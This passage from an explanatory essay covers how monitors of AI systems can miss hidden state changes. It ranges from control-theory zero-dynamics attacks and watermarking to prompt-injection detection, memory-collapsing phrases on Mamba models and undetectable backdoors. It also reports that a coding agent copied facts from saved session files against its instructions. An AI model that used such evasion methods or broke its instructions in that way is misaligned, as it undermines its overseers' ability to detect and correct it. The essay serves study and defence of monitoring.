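In the experiments, even a blocklist containing the name of every planted skill flagged none of 275 infected skills that agents had written, because the agents chose new names. Wu and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply to scanners that read the agent's own skills, but those scanners still made many errors. A standard code scanner caught 85 per cent of the infected skills and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the clean ones. After the researchers rewrote one line of the planted code, it caught only 7 per cent of the infected skills. A classifier for prompt injection caught 11 per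 cent and wrongly flagged 43 per cent of the clean skills.

None of this requires access to activations, since the infected skill is plain text that the agent has written and saved. A four-line addition to the agent's instructions, with an instruction to distrust the kind of wording that had prompted the copying, worked best in the tests. It cut the rate to at most 1.8 per cent with six models on two sets of tasks. This is consistent with the theorem, because the addition changes the instructions under which the agent writes.

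## How a system's state can change while its output does not

The operator of a power grid or a chemical plant has to judge what is happening inside it from a limited number of gauges. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use for such systems, gives the exact conditions under which an attacker can change a system's internal state while the gauges still look normal. The conditions below apply to linear systems, and language models are not linear. But a reader can work through a hidden change in a small linear system with a pocket calculator, which is impossible with the assistant that lost its salary rule.

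### A system with one gauge

A linear system has a state $x$, an input $u$ and an output $y$, and it moves in steps:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k)$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay fixed. A Mamba layer has the same form, but its matrices change from token to token. The fixed system is *observable* if its inputs and outputs over time determine its starting state. A system with a state of $n$ numbers is observable when the matrix that stacks $C, CA, \ldots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$, because then no two starting states produce the same outputs for the same inputs.

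A state of two numbers is enough for an example:

$$x_1(k+1) = 0.5\,x_1(k) + x_2(k) + u(k)$$

$$x_2(k+1) = 0.5\,x_2(k) - 0.7\,u(k)$$

$$y(k) = x_1(k)$$

The gauge shows only $x_1$. The system is stable, because without input both numbers eventually shrink to zero from any starting values. It is also observable, because without input the operator can find the starting value of $x_2$ by subtracting half of the first reading from the second.

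Suppose an attacker can inject the input without the operator's knowledge. The system starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.01$, and the attacker sets $u = -x_2$ at every step. In the first equation, the input cancels $x_2$, so the gauge stays at zero. In the second equation, half of $x_2$ remains and the input adds 0.7 times $x_2$, so $x_2$ grows by a factor of 1.2 per step.

| Step | $x_2$ under attack | Gauge under attack | Gauge without the attack, same start |
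|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0 | under 0.0001 |
| 50 | 91 | 0 | under 0.0001 |

If $x_2$ were the pressure in a boiler, the boiler could burst with the gauge still at zero.

### Which attacks stay hidden

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proved which attacks have this property. The proof begins with the previous section's rule that a monitor must give the same verdict on the same readings. An attack is therefore undetectable if some unattacked run, from some starting state, would have produced the same output. In the example, a system at rest also reads zero forever, so a monitor that treated a row of zeros as an attack would raise a false alarm whenever that happened.

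Because the system is linear, subtracting the unattacked run from the attacked one leaves another possible motion of the same system. The attack drives this motion, which produces zero output at every step. Engineers call such motions the *zero dynamics*, and by the theorem, an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites nothing else. The gauge can still show changing, nonzero readings, as long as an unattacked system that started in a different state would have shown the same ones.

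Finding these motions is a matter of algebra. If the attacker can inject inputs but cannot alter the readings, hidden motions exist when some number $s$, non-zero state $x$ and input $g$ satisfy

$$(sI - A)\,x - B\,g = 0, \qquad C\,x = 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The example has the solution $s = 1.2$, $x = (0, 1)$, $g = -1$, which is the attack in the table.

The readings themselves show how narrow the gap is. Without an attack, each reading equals the one before it minus a quarter of the one before that, whatever the start. A hidden input breaks this pattern by

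$$y(k+2) - y(k+1) + 0.25\,y(k) = u(k+1) - 1.2\,u(k)$$

An operator who does not know the starting state can learn nothing more about the attack from the gauge. Only an input that grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step stays out of the gauge's readings, while a steady push, a single jolt or an input that grows by a factor of 1.3 would show up in them.

The harm a hidden motion can do depends on the size of $s$. If the 0.7 in the second equation were 0.3, the factor would be 0.8 and the hidden motion would die away. Eslami and Khorasani (2025), in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication*, make the same distinction between attacks whose effects fade and attacks that send the state to infinity while the output stays unchanged. They give the flight control of fighter aircraft as an example of where the second kind can occur.

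The attack stays hidden partly because the operator does not know the starting state. Someone who knew that $x_2$ started at 0.01 would expect a reading of 0.010 at step 1, so a reading of zero would reveal the attack. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) show in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* that if the detector knows the starting state completely, only attacks that add nothing to the output remain undetectable. In the example, every input reaches the gauge one step later, so no attack could stay hidden for longer than one step.

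That protection assumes a perfect gauge. Suppose the system is known to start at rest, and the attacker injects 0.01 once and cancels its effect on the gauge from then on. The gauge reads 0.01 for one step and zero afterwards, while $x_2$ reaches about −31 by step 50. If the gauge has random errors of around 0.01, nobody would notice. Pasqualetti and colleagues acknowledge that noise never makes an undetectable attack detectable, and that it allows additional attacks whose effects are compatible with the noise.

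### What an extra reading can do

$x_2$ is hidden even though the system is observable, because observability assumes that the operator knows the inputs. An operator who can see $u$ can compute $x_2(k) = y(k+1) - 0.5\,y(k) - u(k)$ and watch it grow. A gauge on $x_2$ would also show the growth. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, report more generally that detectors based on discrepancies in a system's input are more capable than those based on discrepancies in its output.

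Which quantities a monitor measures can matter more than how many it measures. In a model power grid with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues gave the monitor the rotor angle and rotor speed of the first generator. Signals injected at two points of the grid drove the other two generators unstable, while the first did not deviate at all. They then replaced the speed reading with a voltage angle from elsewhere in the grid. The monitor still had two readings and some attacks remained undetectable, but the solutions they list for $s$ all correspond to motions that die away.

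Where no suitable gauge exists, engineers can build a substitute. Eslami and Khorasani run an auxiliary system beside the plant. It receives the same input and has no zero dynamics, so an injected signal that leaves the plant's output unchanged will disturb the auxiliary system's output. An attacker could also try to falsify the auxiliary system's messages, which an earlier design assumed would not happen. In the newer design, each message determines when the next one is due. The control centre calculates that time itself, and a message that arrives at the wrong time is evidence of tampering.

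### Static, dynamic and active monitors

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three classes of monitor.

| Monitor | What it does | What it can detect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | checks whether the readings at one moment fit together | nothing, because a single gauge can show any value |
| Dynamic | checks whether the whole history of readings fits the system's equations | every hidden input except one that grows by 1.2 per step |
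| Active | does the same, and also injects a signal of its own | the same as the dynamic monitor |

A static monitor detects false readings only if they contradict each other, and it cannot detect any attack on the state. On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, an attacker can go undetected by falsifying as few as four measurements. A dynamic monitor of the same grid detects every falsification, however many measurements the attacker controls, as long as the measurement of a single rotor angle is reliable. The monitor can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from the history of that angle and compare the other measurements with the reconstruction. A text filter that judges each of a language model's answers separately resembles a static monitor.

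Active monitoring does not help either. The operator adds a secret signal $w$ to the input, but in a linear system the effects of separate inputs add. The operator subtracts what $w$ should contribute to the readings, which leaves $u(k+1) - 1.2\,u(k)$, the same quantity as before. The attack contributes nothing to the output with or without $w$, so the attacker does not need to know $w$.

This is a worst-case result, because Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the system's matrices and its full state at every moment, and who has unlimited computing power.

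### Replayed readings

Many attackers have no mathematical model of the plant, but they can still carry out a *replay attack* if they control the sensor channel. They record the gauge readings during normal operation, then play the recording back to the operator while damaging the plant. A common type of detector compares each reading with a prediction, and a recording of normal operation can look as plausible as a live signal. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detector's alarm rate during a replay can converge to its false alarm rate, in which case an alarm doesn't help the operator tell a replay from normal operation.

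An injected signal does help against a replay attack. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) describes this method, called physical watermarking, in which the operator injects random noise and checks that the system responds to it as the model predicts. In the example, today's readings should deviate from the usual pattern by $w(k+1) - 1.2\,w(k)$, with today's values of $w$, but a recording from last week contains the response to last week's values. The replay fails because it discards the live response to the operator's signal, whereas the attack in the table leaves that response intact. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack. A better-informed attacker could pass on the live readings and subtract only the effect of the attack.

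The injected signal disturbs the plant it protects. For linear systems, engineers can calculate both the disturbance and the gain in detection. The calculation is much harder for nonlinear systems, so Chen, Cecilia and colleagues use bounds, including a lower bound on how far the output must move when the input changes. This lower bound is zero, and therefore useless, unless the input affects the measured output immediately. When it does not, they suggest defining an additional output that the input does affect immediately.

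*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a neural network that uses camera images to steer a simulated robot arm around a moving human arm. An attacker replaces the live images with recorded ones. The defence adds a private random signal to the robot's commands. An encoder compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how that list should change, given the commands actually sent. During a replay, the prediction errors keep the same average but scatter more widely, because the random signal from the recording and the current one both contribute to them. The detector therefore accumulates evidence over many images. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear near its current operating point, and it assumes that the recorded scene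 resembles the present one and that the attacker cannot observe the private signal.

### Questions with known answers

An operator of a language model can do something similar by asking it a question. For example, after the tenth question about holidays, a monitor could ask the assistant whether it may show salaries. The assistant should say no if it still has the rule, but it may say yes if it has lost it, so that the latent error appears in the output before a user encounters it.

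The theorem on active monitors depends on linearity, so it does not rule this out. If two runs of a linear system start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between their outputs is the same whatever those inputs are. In a language model, that difference depends on the input. The two assistants, for example, give the same answers about holidays but different ones about salaries. The simplest system of this kind has the output $y = x \cdot u$. An input of 0 hides the state, and an input of 1 reveals it. Mamba works a little like this. It computes $C_t$ from the current token, so that token affects which part of the model's memory reaches the output.

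A language model also has a practical advantage over a power plant, because an operator can save the model's state, ask the question in a copy and then discard the copy. This takes some extra computation but doesn't disturb the user's conversation.

Researchers have used such questions mainly to study accidental loss of information. When a conversation outgrows the space available for it, many systems replace the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this on Claude, Anthropic's model, with 2,000 pharmacology facts that filled 111,000 characters. After compaction to about 3,000 characters, the model answered 8 of 20 randomly chosen questions correctly and responded to the other 12 that the information was gone. A separate store of the same facts provided the answers to all 20.

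With only 20 questions, the true share of correct answers could be from about 19 to 64 per cent. Even 40 per cent is suspiciously high, because a summary that preserved 800 facts would have used fewer than four characters for each. Unless the facts followed a strong pattern, some of the right answers probably came from what the model learned about pharmacology in training. A known-answer question tests memory only if the model has no other way to find the answer.

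*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed ten known facts through repeated compactions in coding agents. An agent without a separate memory had none of the facts left in its working text after 106 of 108 compactions. The two exceptions came after one of the agent's own searches happened to bring the facts back, and the next summary lost them again. An agent with a separate memory had all ten facts restored after each of its 138 compactions.

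Near the end of the run, the agent without a memory searched its saved session files for the facts and copied them out, although every phase's instructions prohibited this. If questioned at that point, it could have answered correctly despite having worked without the facts for almost the whole run. The study avoided mistaking such an answer for evidence that the agent had the facts all along by also checking the working text after each compaction, which is closer to measuring $x_2$ directly than to asking a question.

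One question also covers only one part of what a model should remember. *MemTrace* (2026), a test of memory across many conversations, therefore uses several questions about the same fact. It varies how many sessions ago the fact first appeared, and whether the question is about its current state, an earlier state or how it has changed. It also includes questions about things nobody mentioned and questions with misleading evidence. An assistant could correctly answer a question about a rule's current wording but get last month's wording wrong.

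#### Known answers against attackers

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model to process, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model then follows. Known-answer detection tells a separate model to repeat a random key and ignore the text below it. If the key is missing from the reply, that model has probably followed an instruction in the text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested the plain version of this check in *DataSentinel*. It raised false alarms on up to 10 per cent of clean texts and missed up to 21 per cent of attacks. They then trained the checking model to be more likely to follow injected instructions, which makes the check more sensitive. False alarms fell to 1 per cent or less, and misses to at most 7 per cent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, about a tenth of the 15.3 seconds that the main model needed for its task.

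They also tested attackers who knew everything about the check except the key and optimised their texts to pass it. The plain version missed between 18 and 93 per cent of these attacks, depending on the application's task. The trained version missed at most 6 per cent on six of the seven tasks, but 87 per cent on the seventh. In that task, the application had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to judge a different text in the same way. Such an attack can work by altering the data alone, without any instruction, so nothing in the text competes with the request to repeat the key. Like the input that grows by 1.2 per step, the attack affects something the test does not measure.

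This check examines the incoming text, not what the working model retains. Passing it did not guarantee safety even when Liu, Jia and colleagues used the same model for the check and the work, one that its makers had hardened against injection. With an optimised attack, the check missed 99 per cent of the attacks, and 5 per cent of those missed still made the model carry out the attacker's task. In those cases, the model returned the key as asked during the check but followed the injected instructions when doing its job. Likewise, a correct answer to the salary question is good evidence about that question but weaker evidence about the next one.

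### From linear systems to language models

The rule about identical readings also holds for language models. For a linear system, an engineer can solve an equation to describe the undetectable attacks or prove that there are none, but no comparable calculation exists for a large language model. Failing to find a hidden attack on such a model is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Discrete inputs make exact concealment harder. The attack on the two-number system works because $u$ can take any value, including the one that exactly cancels $x_2$. An attacker who writes a prompt has to choose from a finite vocabulary, and there may be no sequence of tokens that produces an exact cancellation. This helps a monitor that reads next-token probabilities much more than one that reads only the text, because the text is also discrete. If an attack lowers the probability of "True" from 90 to 80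 per cent, software that always picks the most probable token still prints "True", so a rough cancellation is enough to leave the text unchanged.

Most people who attack language models also know much less than the attacker in the theorem. Someone who hides a phrase in a résumé submits it once, without seeing the rest of the prompt or the model's state. The operator can read the phrase because it is part of the input, whereas the attack in the example depends on an input that the operator cannot see. Against this attacker, a question that the operator keeps secret can be as useful as a watermark is against a replay. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can test the attack on a copy, but still has to guess the questions. An insider with access to the server, who can read the model's state and change it at any step, is much closer to the attacker in the theorem.

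## The evasion existence theorem for state space models

For a linear system with fixed matrices, an engineer can calculate whether hidden attacks exist. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, March 2026) claims in its "evasion existence theorem" that every output-only defence of a state space language model such as Mamba misses some attack on the model's memory. The published proof does not establish this, but a narrower statement holds.

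### How Mamba forgets

A Mamba layer updates its memory at each token by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, and $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, the paper that introduced the architecture, build $A_t$ from two parts:

$$A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \Delta_t = \text{softplus}(b + W x_t)$$

Training sets $A$, $b$ and $W$, which then stay fixed. The step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the current token, and the softplus function is there only to keep it positive. Because $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, each number in the memory decays separately, and a larger step size makes it decay faster.

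The spectral radius of $A_t$ is the fraction of the slowest-fading number that remains after one step. The table shows a number whose entry in $A$ is −1, one of the starting values that Gu and Dao use.

| Step size | Kept after one token (the spectral radius) | Kept after ten such tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.000006 |

Training starts with step sizes between about 0.001 and 0.1. A small radius destroys old memory quickly. In the last row, the radius is 0.3, so after ten tokens only about 0.000006 (0.3 to the tenth power) of the old memory remains.

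Le Mercier and colleagues use the same compounding to explain why a short phrase is enough. If the old memory is 1,000 times as strong as what one new token adds, six tokens with a radius of 0.3 shrink it below the latest token's contribution. At a radius of 0.99, this takes 688 tokens. Since every token in Mamba has a radius below 1, ordinary text also overwrites the memory eventually, but much more slowly.

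A low radius guarantees that everything in the layer fades, but a single number that fades slowly keeps the radius high even if all the others have gone. Mamba-130M, a small model that Bonetto used for most experiments, keeps 24,576 numbers per layer, in 1,536 channels of 16.

Fast forgetting is also part of the design. Gu and Dao tested layers on a task that requires remembering certain tokens scattered among filler. A layer with a fixed step size scored 18.3 per cent, and one whose step size depended on the token scored 97.0 per cent. They point out that the second kind of layer can reset its memory between unrelated documents. A sudden drop in the radius may therefore mean that the model is working properly.

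Mamba also loses information without an attacker. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier findings that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance, and that Mamba can recall information only from text up to a certain length. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) adds that repetitive input can shift the step size and speed up forgetting. Designers cannot simply push the radius towards 1 to prevent this. According to *Mamba Modulation* (2025), eigenvalues near 0 can make the state vanish on long inputs, but those near 1 can make it explode.

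### How long a memory lasts

Bonetto turns the radius into a number of tokens. After $t$ tokens with the same $A_t$, the old memory is at most $\kappa \rho^t$ times its original size. Here $\rho$ is the spectral radius, and $\kappa$ is a condition number that allows for interaction between the numbers in the memory. Let $r$ be the strength of the old memory relative to the new input that builds up on top of it, and count the old memory as lost once it falls to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that input. Solving $\kappa \rho^H r = \varepsilon$ gives the memory horizon:

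$$H = \frac{\ln(\kappa r / \varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

For a radius of 0.98 and a condition number of 3, Bonetto reports a horizon of 1.17 million tokens, which falls to 45 under attack. The formula does not give these figures. With a threshold of 0.00001 and old and new input of equal strength, it gives the following:

| Spectral radius | Horizon from the formula | Horizon in the paper |
|---|---|---|
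| 0.99 | about 1,250 tokens | about 1,150 |
| 0.98 | about 620 tokens | 1.17 million |
| 0.32 (under attack) | about 11 tokens | 45 |

The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because memory fades faster at 0.98 than at 0.99 and so cannot last a thousand times longer. The small difference at 0.99 comes from a simpler formula that omits the condition number $\kappa$. To reach 1.17 million tokens at 0.98, the old memory would have to start more than $10^{10{,}000}$ times as strong as the new input. The condition number of 3 is also doubtful, because the numbers in a diagonal matrix do not interact. This makes $\kappa$ equal to 1 and the horizon at 0.98 about 570 tokens.

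The corrected horizon still collapses under attack, but by a factor of about 56 instead of 26,000. Bonetto tries to explain why the theory predicts a memory of a million tokens when the experiments cover distances of at most 1,000. The corrected horizon is 620 tokens, which is within the range of the experiments, so this explanation is no longer needed.

The experimental link between radius and memory is weaker than the formula suggests. In a test where Mamba-130M had to recall paired items, accuracy was above 80 per cent at radii of 0.95 or more and below 30 per cent at radii under 0.85. The overall correlation was 0.49, so the radius accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in accuracy. However, a separate regression with the mean radius and two related measures accounted for only 2 per cent. Bonetto attributes the low figure to the step-like shape of the relationship, but the 24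 per cent came from the same step-like data.

Bonetto also capped the radius while the model ran. Capping it at 0.99 on all layers reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, although recall had been good at natural radii of 0.95. Bonetto replies that a forced cap on every layer and token is different from a naturally lower radius. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the cap is a poor test of what a naturally lower radius does.

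### What hostile phrases did to Mamba

Le Mercier and colleagues found evidence that text alone can damage the memory when they gave Mamba a True/False test using RoBench-25, a benchmark they built for it. The benchmark contains 120 abstracts from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, each with one true and one false statement to judge. They chose recent papers so that the models could not know the answers from training. GPT-5 drafted the statements, a person checked them and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them again.

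Each prompt contains the first abstract, in some cases a hostile phrase, and up to six other abstracts. Some prompts also have a warning at the start to disregard any order to forget, or a reminder after the last abstract about which one matters. The reminder helped Mamba, but the warning made its performance worse, perhaps because it added more text to process. The full design has 53,760 prompts per model.

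They score the answers with a version of a measure that Paul Heidke introduced in 1926 to judge storm-wind forecasts. It gives 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance.

| Model | Type | Score without an attack | Score with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | state space model | 0.242 | 62 per cent lower on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | state space model | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
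| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | close to zero skill | 41 per cent higher on average |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 on average |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid of both | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid of both | 0.892 | 0.900 to 1.000 for six phrases, 0.683 for one |

The 62 per cent loss is a large share of a low initial skill. When half the statements are true, skill is roughly twice the accuracy minus one, so Mamba's accuracy of 61.5 per cent corresponds to a skill of about 0.23. Losing seven or eight percentage points of accuracy removes most of that skill.

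Pythia is the fairest comparison for Mamba, because they are similar in size and, according to Gu and Dao, were trained on the same data. But Pythia's score starts too low to fall much, so Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3, which starts with a top score and keeps it. SmolLM3, unlike Mamba, was further trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no pure Mamba model of similar size with that training, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

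One phrase that instructed Mamba to forget lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points, but a version that instructed it to remember still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so following the instruction to forget does not fully explain the drop.

Jamba's perfect record on the benchmark did not carry over to prompt injection. When a memory-damaging phrase preceded the injected instruction, the attack's success rate on Jamba rose from 49 to 74 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, it rose from 40 to 51 per cent, but on Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 27 to 17 per cent. The rise on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no recurrent memory, shows that such phrases can also work in other ways. Another phrase, found by an automated search, reduced Mamba's performance to the level of guessing and both Jamba's and Pythia's scores to zero. Pythia has no recurrent memory to overwrite, so that phrase must exploit something else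 as well.

Mamba's answers remained valid in form, but one scoring error shows that a check on form can mislead. With one of the seven phrases, a common method of extracting the answer from the full text removed its first letter, so that "True" became "rue". A strict comparison then marked all 960 answers as wrong. Reading the answers correctly gave an accuracy of 59.7 per cent, which is not significantly below the normal 61.5 per cent. The same error affected an automated search for stronger phrases, and it was the only reason that 38 of the 146 phrases tried on Mamba appeared extremely damaging.

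### The theorem and its proof

Le Mercier and colleagues showed that certain phrases damage certain models. Bonetto's Theorem 3 is much more general. Let $D$ be any output-only detector, with $D = 1$ for an alarm and $D = 0$ for none, and let $\delta$ be any positive number, however small. The theorem asserts that there is an input $x^*$, with output $y(x^*)$, for which

$$\rho(A_t) < \rho_{\text{critical}} \ \text{ for at least one token } t, \qquad \Pr[D(y(x^*)) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta$$

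In words, the input collapses the memory and almost certainly passes the detector. The proof has five steps:

1. Add up the spectral radius over all the tokens of an input. A low total means a collapsed memory.
2. Add up the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under attack and those in normal operation. A low total means normal-looking output.
3. Look for the input that minimises a weighted sum of the two totals, with enough weight on the second to keep it below a small number $\epsilon$.
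4. The radius changes continuously with the step size, and the step size changes smoothly with the input. Conclude that a standard optimisation method finds a suitable input with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
5. The detector reads only the output, and the output is close to normal. Conclude that the input passes with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

### Gaps in the proof

A detector that raises an alarm on every output refutes the theorem as worded, because it is an output-only defence that no input can pass. Nobody would deploy such a detector, but the theorem does not exclude it, because the theorem has no condition on the false positive rate.

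The claim is also false for some models. If training left $W$ at zero, every token would have the same step size and no input could lower the radius. Such a model would have lost the main advantage of Mamba, but it shows that whether a collapsing input exists depends on the trained weights, and the proof contains no analysis of them.

The theorem's condition for a collapse is also too weak. Bonetto's recall experiment found a critical radius of about 0.90, but a single token with a radius of 0.89 still leaves 89 per cent of the slowest-fading number. The condition also counts ordinary text as a collapse, because harmless prompts in another of the paper's experiments had an average radius of 0.894 in the layer that Bonetto measured. The condition would have to require a low radius over several tokens, so that little of the old memory is left.

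#### From step sizes to tokens

Step 4 relies on continuity, which means that a small change in the step size makes a small change in the radius. This does not show that any token produces the step size the attacker needs, because the attacker must choose from a finite vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in Mamba-130M. An optimiser that works with continuous numbers has to round its result to actual tokens, and the rounding can undo the collapse or make the output abnormal.

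An actual existence proof needs a property called surjectivity, which means that every target has some input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove it for a common building block of Transformers. The block normalises its input $x$, applies a continuous function $f$, and adds the original input back, so its output is $f(\text{norm}(x)) + x$. To get a chosen output $y$, one needs an $x$ with

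$$x = y - f(\text{norm}(x))$$

Normalised inputs are bounded, so $f(\text{norm}(x))$ is too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required $x$. The argument works for any continuous $f$, so it probably extends to Mamba's blocks, which also use normalisation and add the input back.

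But this proof assumes an attacker who can directly set the numbers that enter the model. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate such an attack on GPT-2, using input numbers that made the last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that the model could not have seen. People who write prompts can only choose tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to this case. Surjectivity can fail even when the attacker fully controls the prompt's numbers. They prove that when a Transformer's output becomes its next input, two successive outputs can differ only by a limited amount, so some pairs of outputs are unreachable.

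Even a surjectivity proof for tokens would not be enough to prove Theorem 3. The attacker needs a single input that produces both a low radius and a normal output, and showing that each is possible separately does not show that they are possible together.

Injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for Transformers, does not help either. It guarantees that different prompts produce different activations, but not that some prompt produces the activations an attacker wants. In any case, the map from a Mamba layer's input to its step sizes is not injective, because Gu and Dao compute the step sizes of all channels from a much shorter list of numbers.

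#### Assuming that the search succeeds

Step 3 gives enough weight to normal-looking output to keep the divergence below $\epsilon$. This is possible only if some input has both a low divergence and a low radius, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. If there is no such input, more weight pushes the search back towards ordinary prompts, which produce normal output because they leave the model's memory intact. A local minimum found by the optimiser may therefore be a harmless prompt.

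The probability $1 - \delta$ also changes meaning. In step 4 it is the chance that the search succeeds from a random starting point, but in step 5 it is the chance that the finished input passes the detector. A search that succeeds 99 times in 100 can still produce an input that the detector catches every time.

The problem with the detector that flags everything also affects step 5, in a milder form. An output that resembles normal output evades only a detector that accepts normal output. A filter that flags 30 per cent of normal answers will also flag about 30 per cent of perfect imitations.

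Bonetto is more cautious in places, stating that the theorem is not an information-theoretic impossibility result and accepting that an output-only defence may succeed against particular families of attack. But the proof does not support the paper's conclusion that no output-only method can cover every attack of the kind the paper constructs.

### A version that holds

The theorem can be repaired by adding the false positive rate and making the existence of the input an assumption. Let $Q$ be the distribution of normal outputs and $S$ the set of outputs on which the detector raises an alarm, so that its false positive rate is $a = Q(S)$. Suppose that some input collapses the state and produces outputs with a distribution $P$ within total variation distance $e$ of $Q$. Then

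$$\Pr[\text{the input passes}] = 1 - P(S) \ge 1 - Q(S) - e = 1 - a - e$$

This restates the earlier limit on every detector from the attacker's side. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a distance of 0.05, the input passes at least 94 per cent of the time. If a detector flags everything, $a$ is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

Both $a$ and $e$ must refer to the same normal outputs. Suppose a filter flags 1 per cent of all normal answers but 40 per cent of normal answers about medicines. If an attack on a question about medicines stays within 0.05 of the usual answers to that question, the guaranteed evasion rate is 55 per cent. Using the filter's overall false positive rate would wrongly give 94 per cent.

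The repaired version holds for any system and any hidden change, so whatever is special about Mamba or other state space models has to come from the assumption that a suitable input exists. Researchers have to show separately for each model that one does, but a single example is enough. They would present the input, compute the radius at each token and compare the output probabilities with normal ones. This comparison is exact for a one-word answer, but for long answers they would have to add up divergences or draw many samples.

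The easiest inputs to find that satisfy the repaired theorem are probably harmless. For example, a prompt might contain two unrelated documents and a question about the second. A well-trained Mamba may reset its memory at the boundary, as Gu and Dao intended, and its answer will be normal because it does not depend on the first document. To describe an attack, the theorem must also require that the model will later need the information it lost. The assistant with the salary rule would meet that condition if someone could find an input that erases the rule without changing its answers about holidays.

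### Whether the published attacks qualify

Bonetto's experiments do not provide such an input. Under attack, the average radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy fell from 72.3 to 19.8 per cent, so the content of the outputs changed a great deal. The total variation distance between the normal and attacked answers is at least the fall in accuracy, so it averaged at least 0.525 over the prompts. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the minimum passing rate guaranteed by the repaired theorem would be at most 46.5 per cent.

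The attacks may still pass many output-only detectors, as Mamba's wrong "True" does, but a monitor that saw both the input and the output and could work out the answers would detect many of these failures. On programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 48 to 12 per cent, and running the tests is a way to check the output.

The seven phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues tested come closer, since none lowered Mamba's accuracy by more than 8.1 points. The distance could therefore be much smaller, but the change in accuracy gives only a lower limit on it, because some wrong answers may have become right while more right ones became wrong.

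Bonetto also ran three output-only filters against the attacks, but the results are hard to use because the reported figures conflict. The best filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 31 per cent of attacks with a reported false positive rate of 2 per cent. If both figures are right, the outputs differed from normal ones by at least 0.29 even when judged without the questions, which is far from a close imitation. However, Bonetto also reports a precision of 42 per cent on 250 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, which would mean that the filter flagged about 43 per cent of the harmless ones. In that case, it did worse than random guessing, and its failure is weak evidence about what a competent output-only defence could detect.

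## Models that behave normally on every test

A hostile phrase damages one run of a sound model, but whoever trained a model may also have altered it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications withheld from the company and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor. It sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

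Spot checks will probably miss such applications because they are rare. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in some settings, no feasible test can reveal the backdoor.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Suppose a tester receives a model and has to decide whether it came from an honest training method or from one that plants a backdoor. Let $h$ be an honest model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient tester $T$ satisfies

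$$\bigl|\Pr[T \text{ flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[T \text{ flags } h]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the tester's true and false positive rates. The number $n$ sets the level of security, like the length of a password, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. "Efficient" again means running in polynomial time.

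A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if testers who can give the model any input and read its output cannot detect it. It is *white-box undetectable* if even testers who have the model's complete description, including every weight, cannot detect it.

### Why testing does not find the trigger

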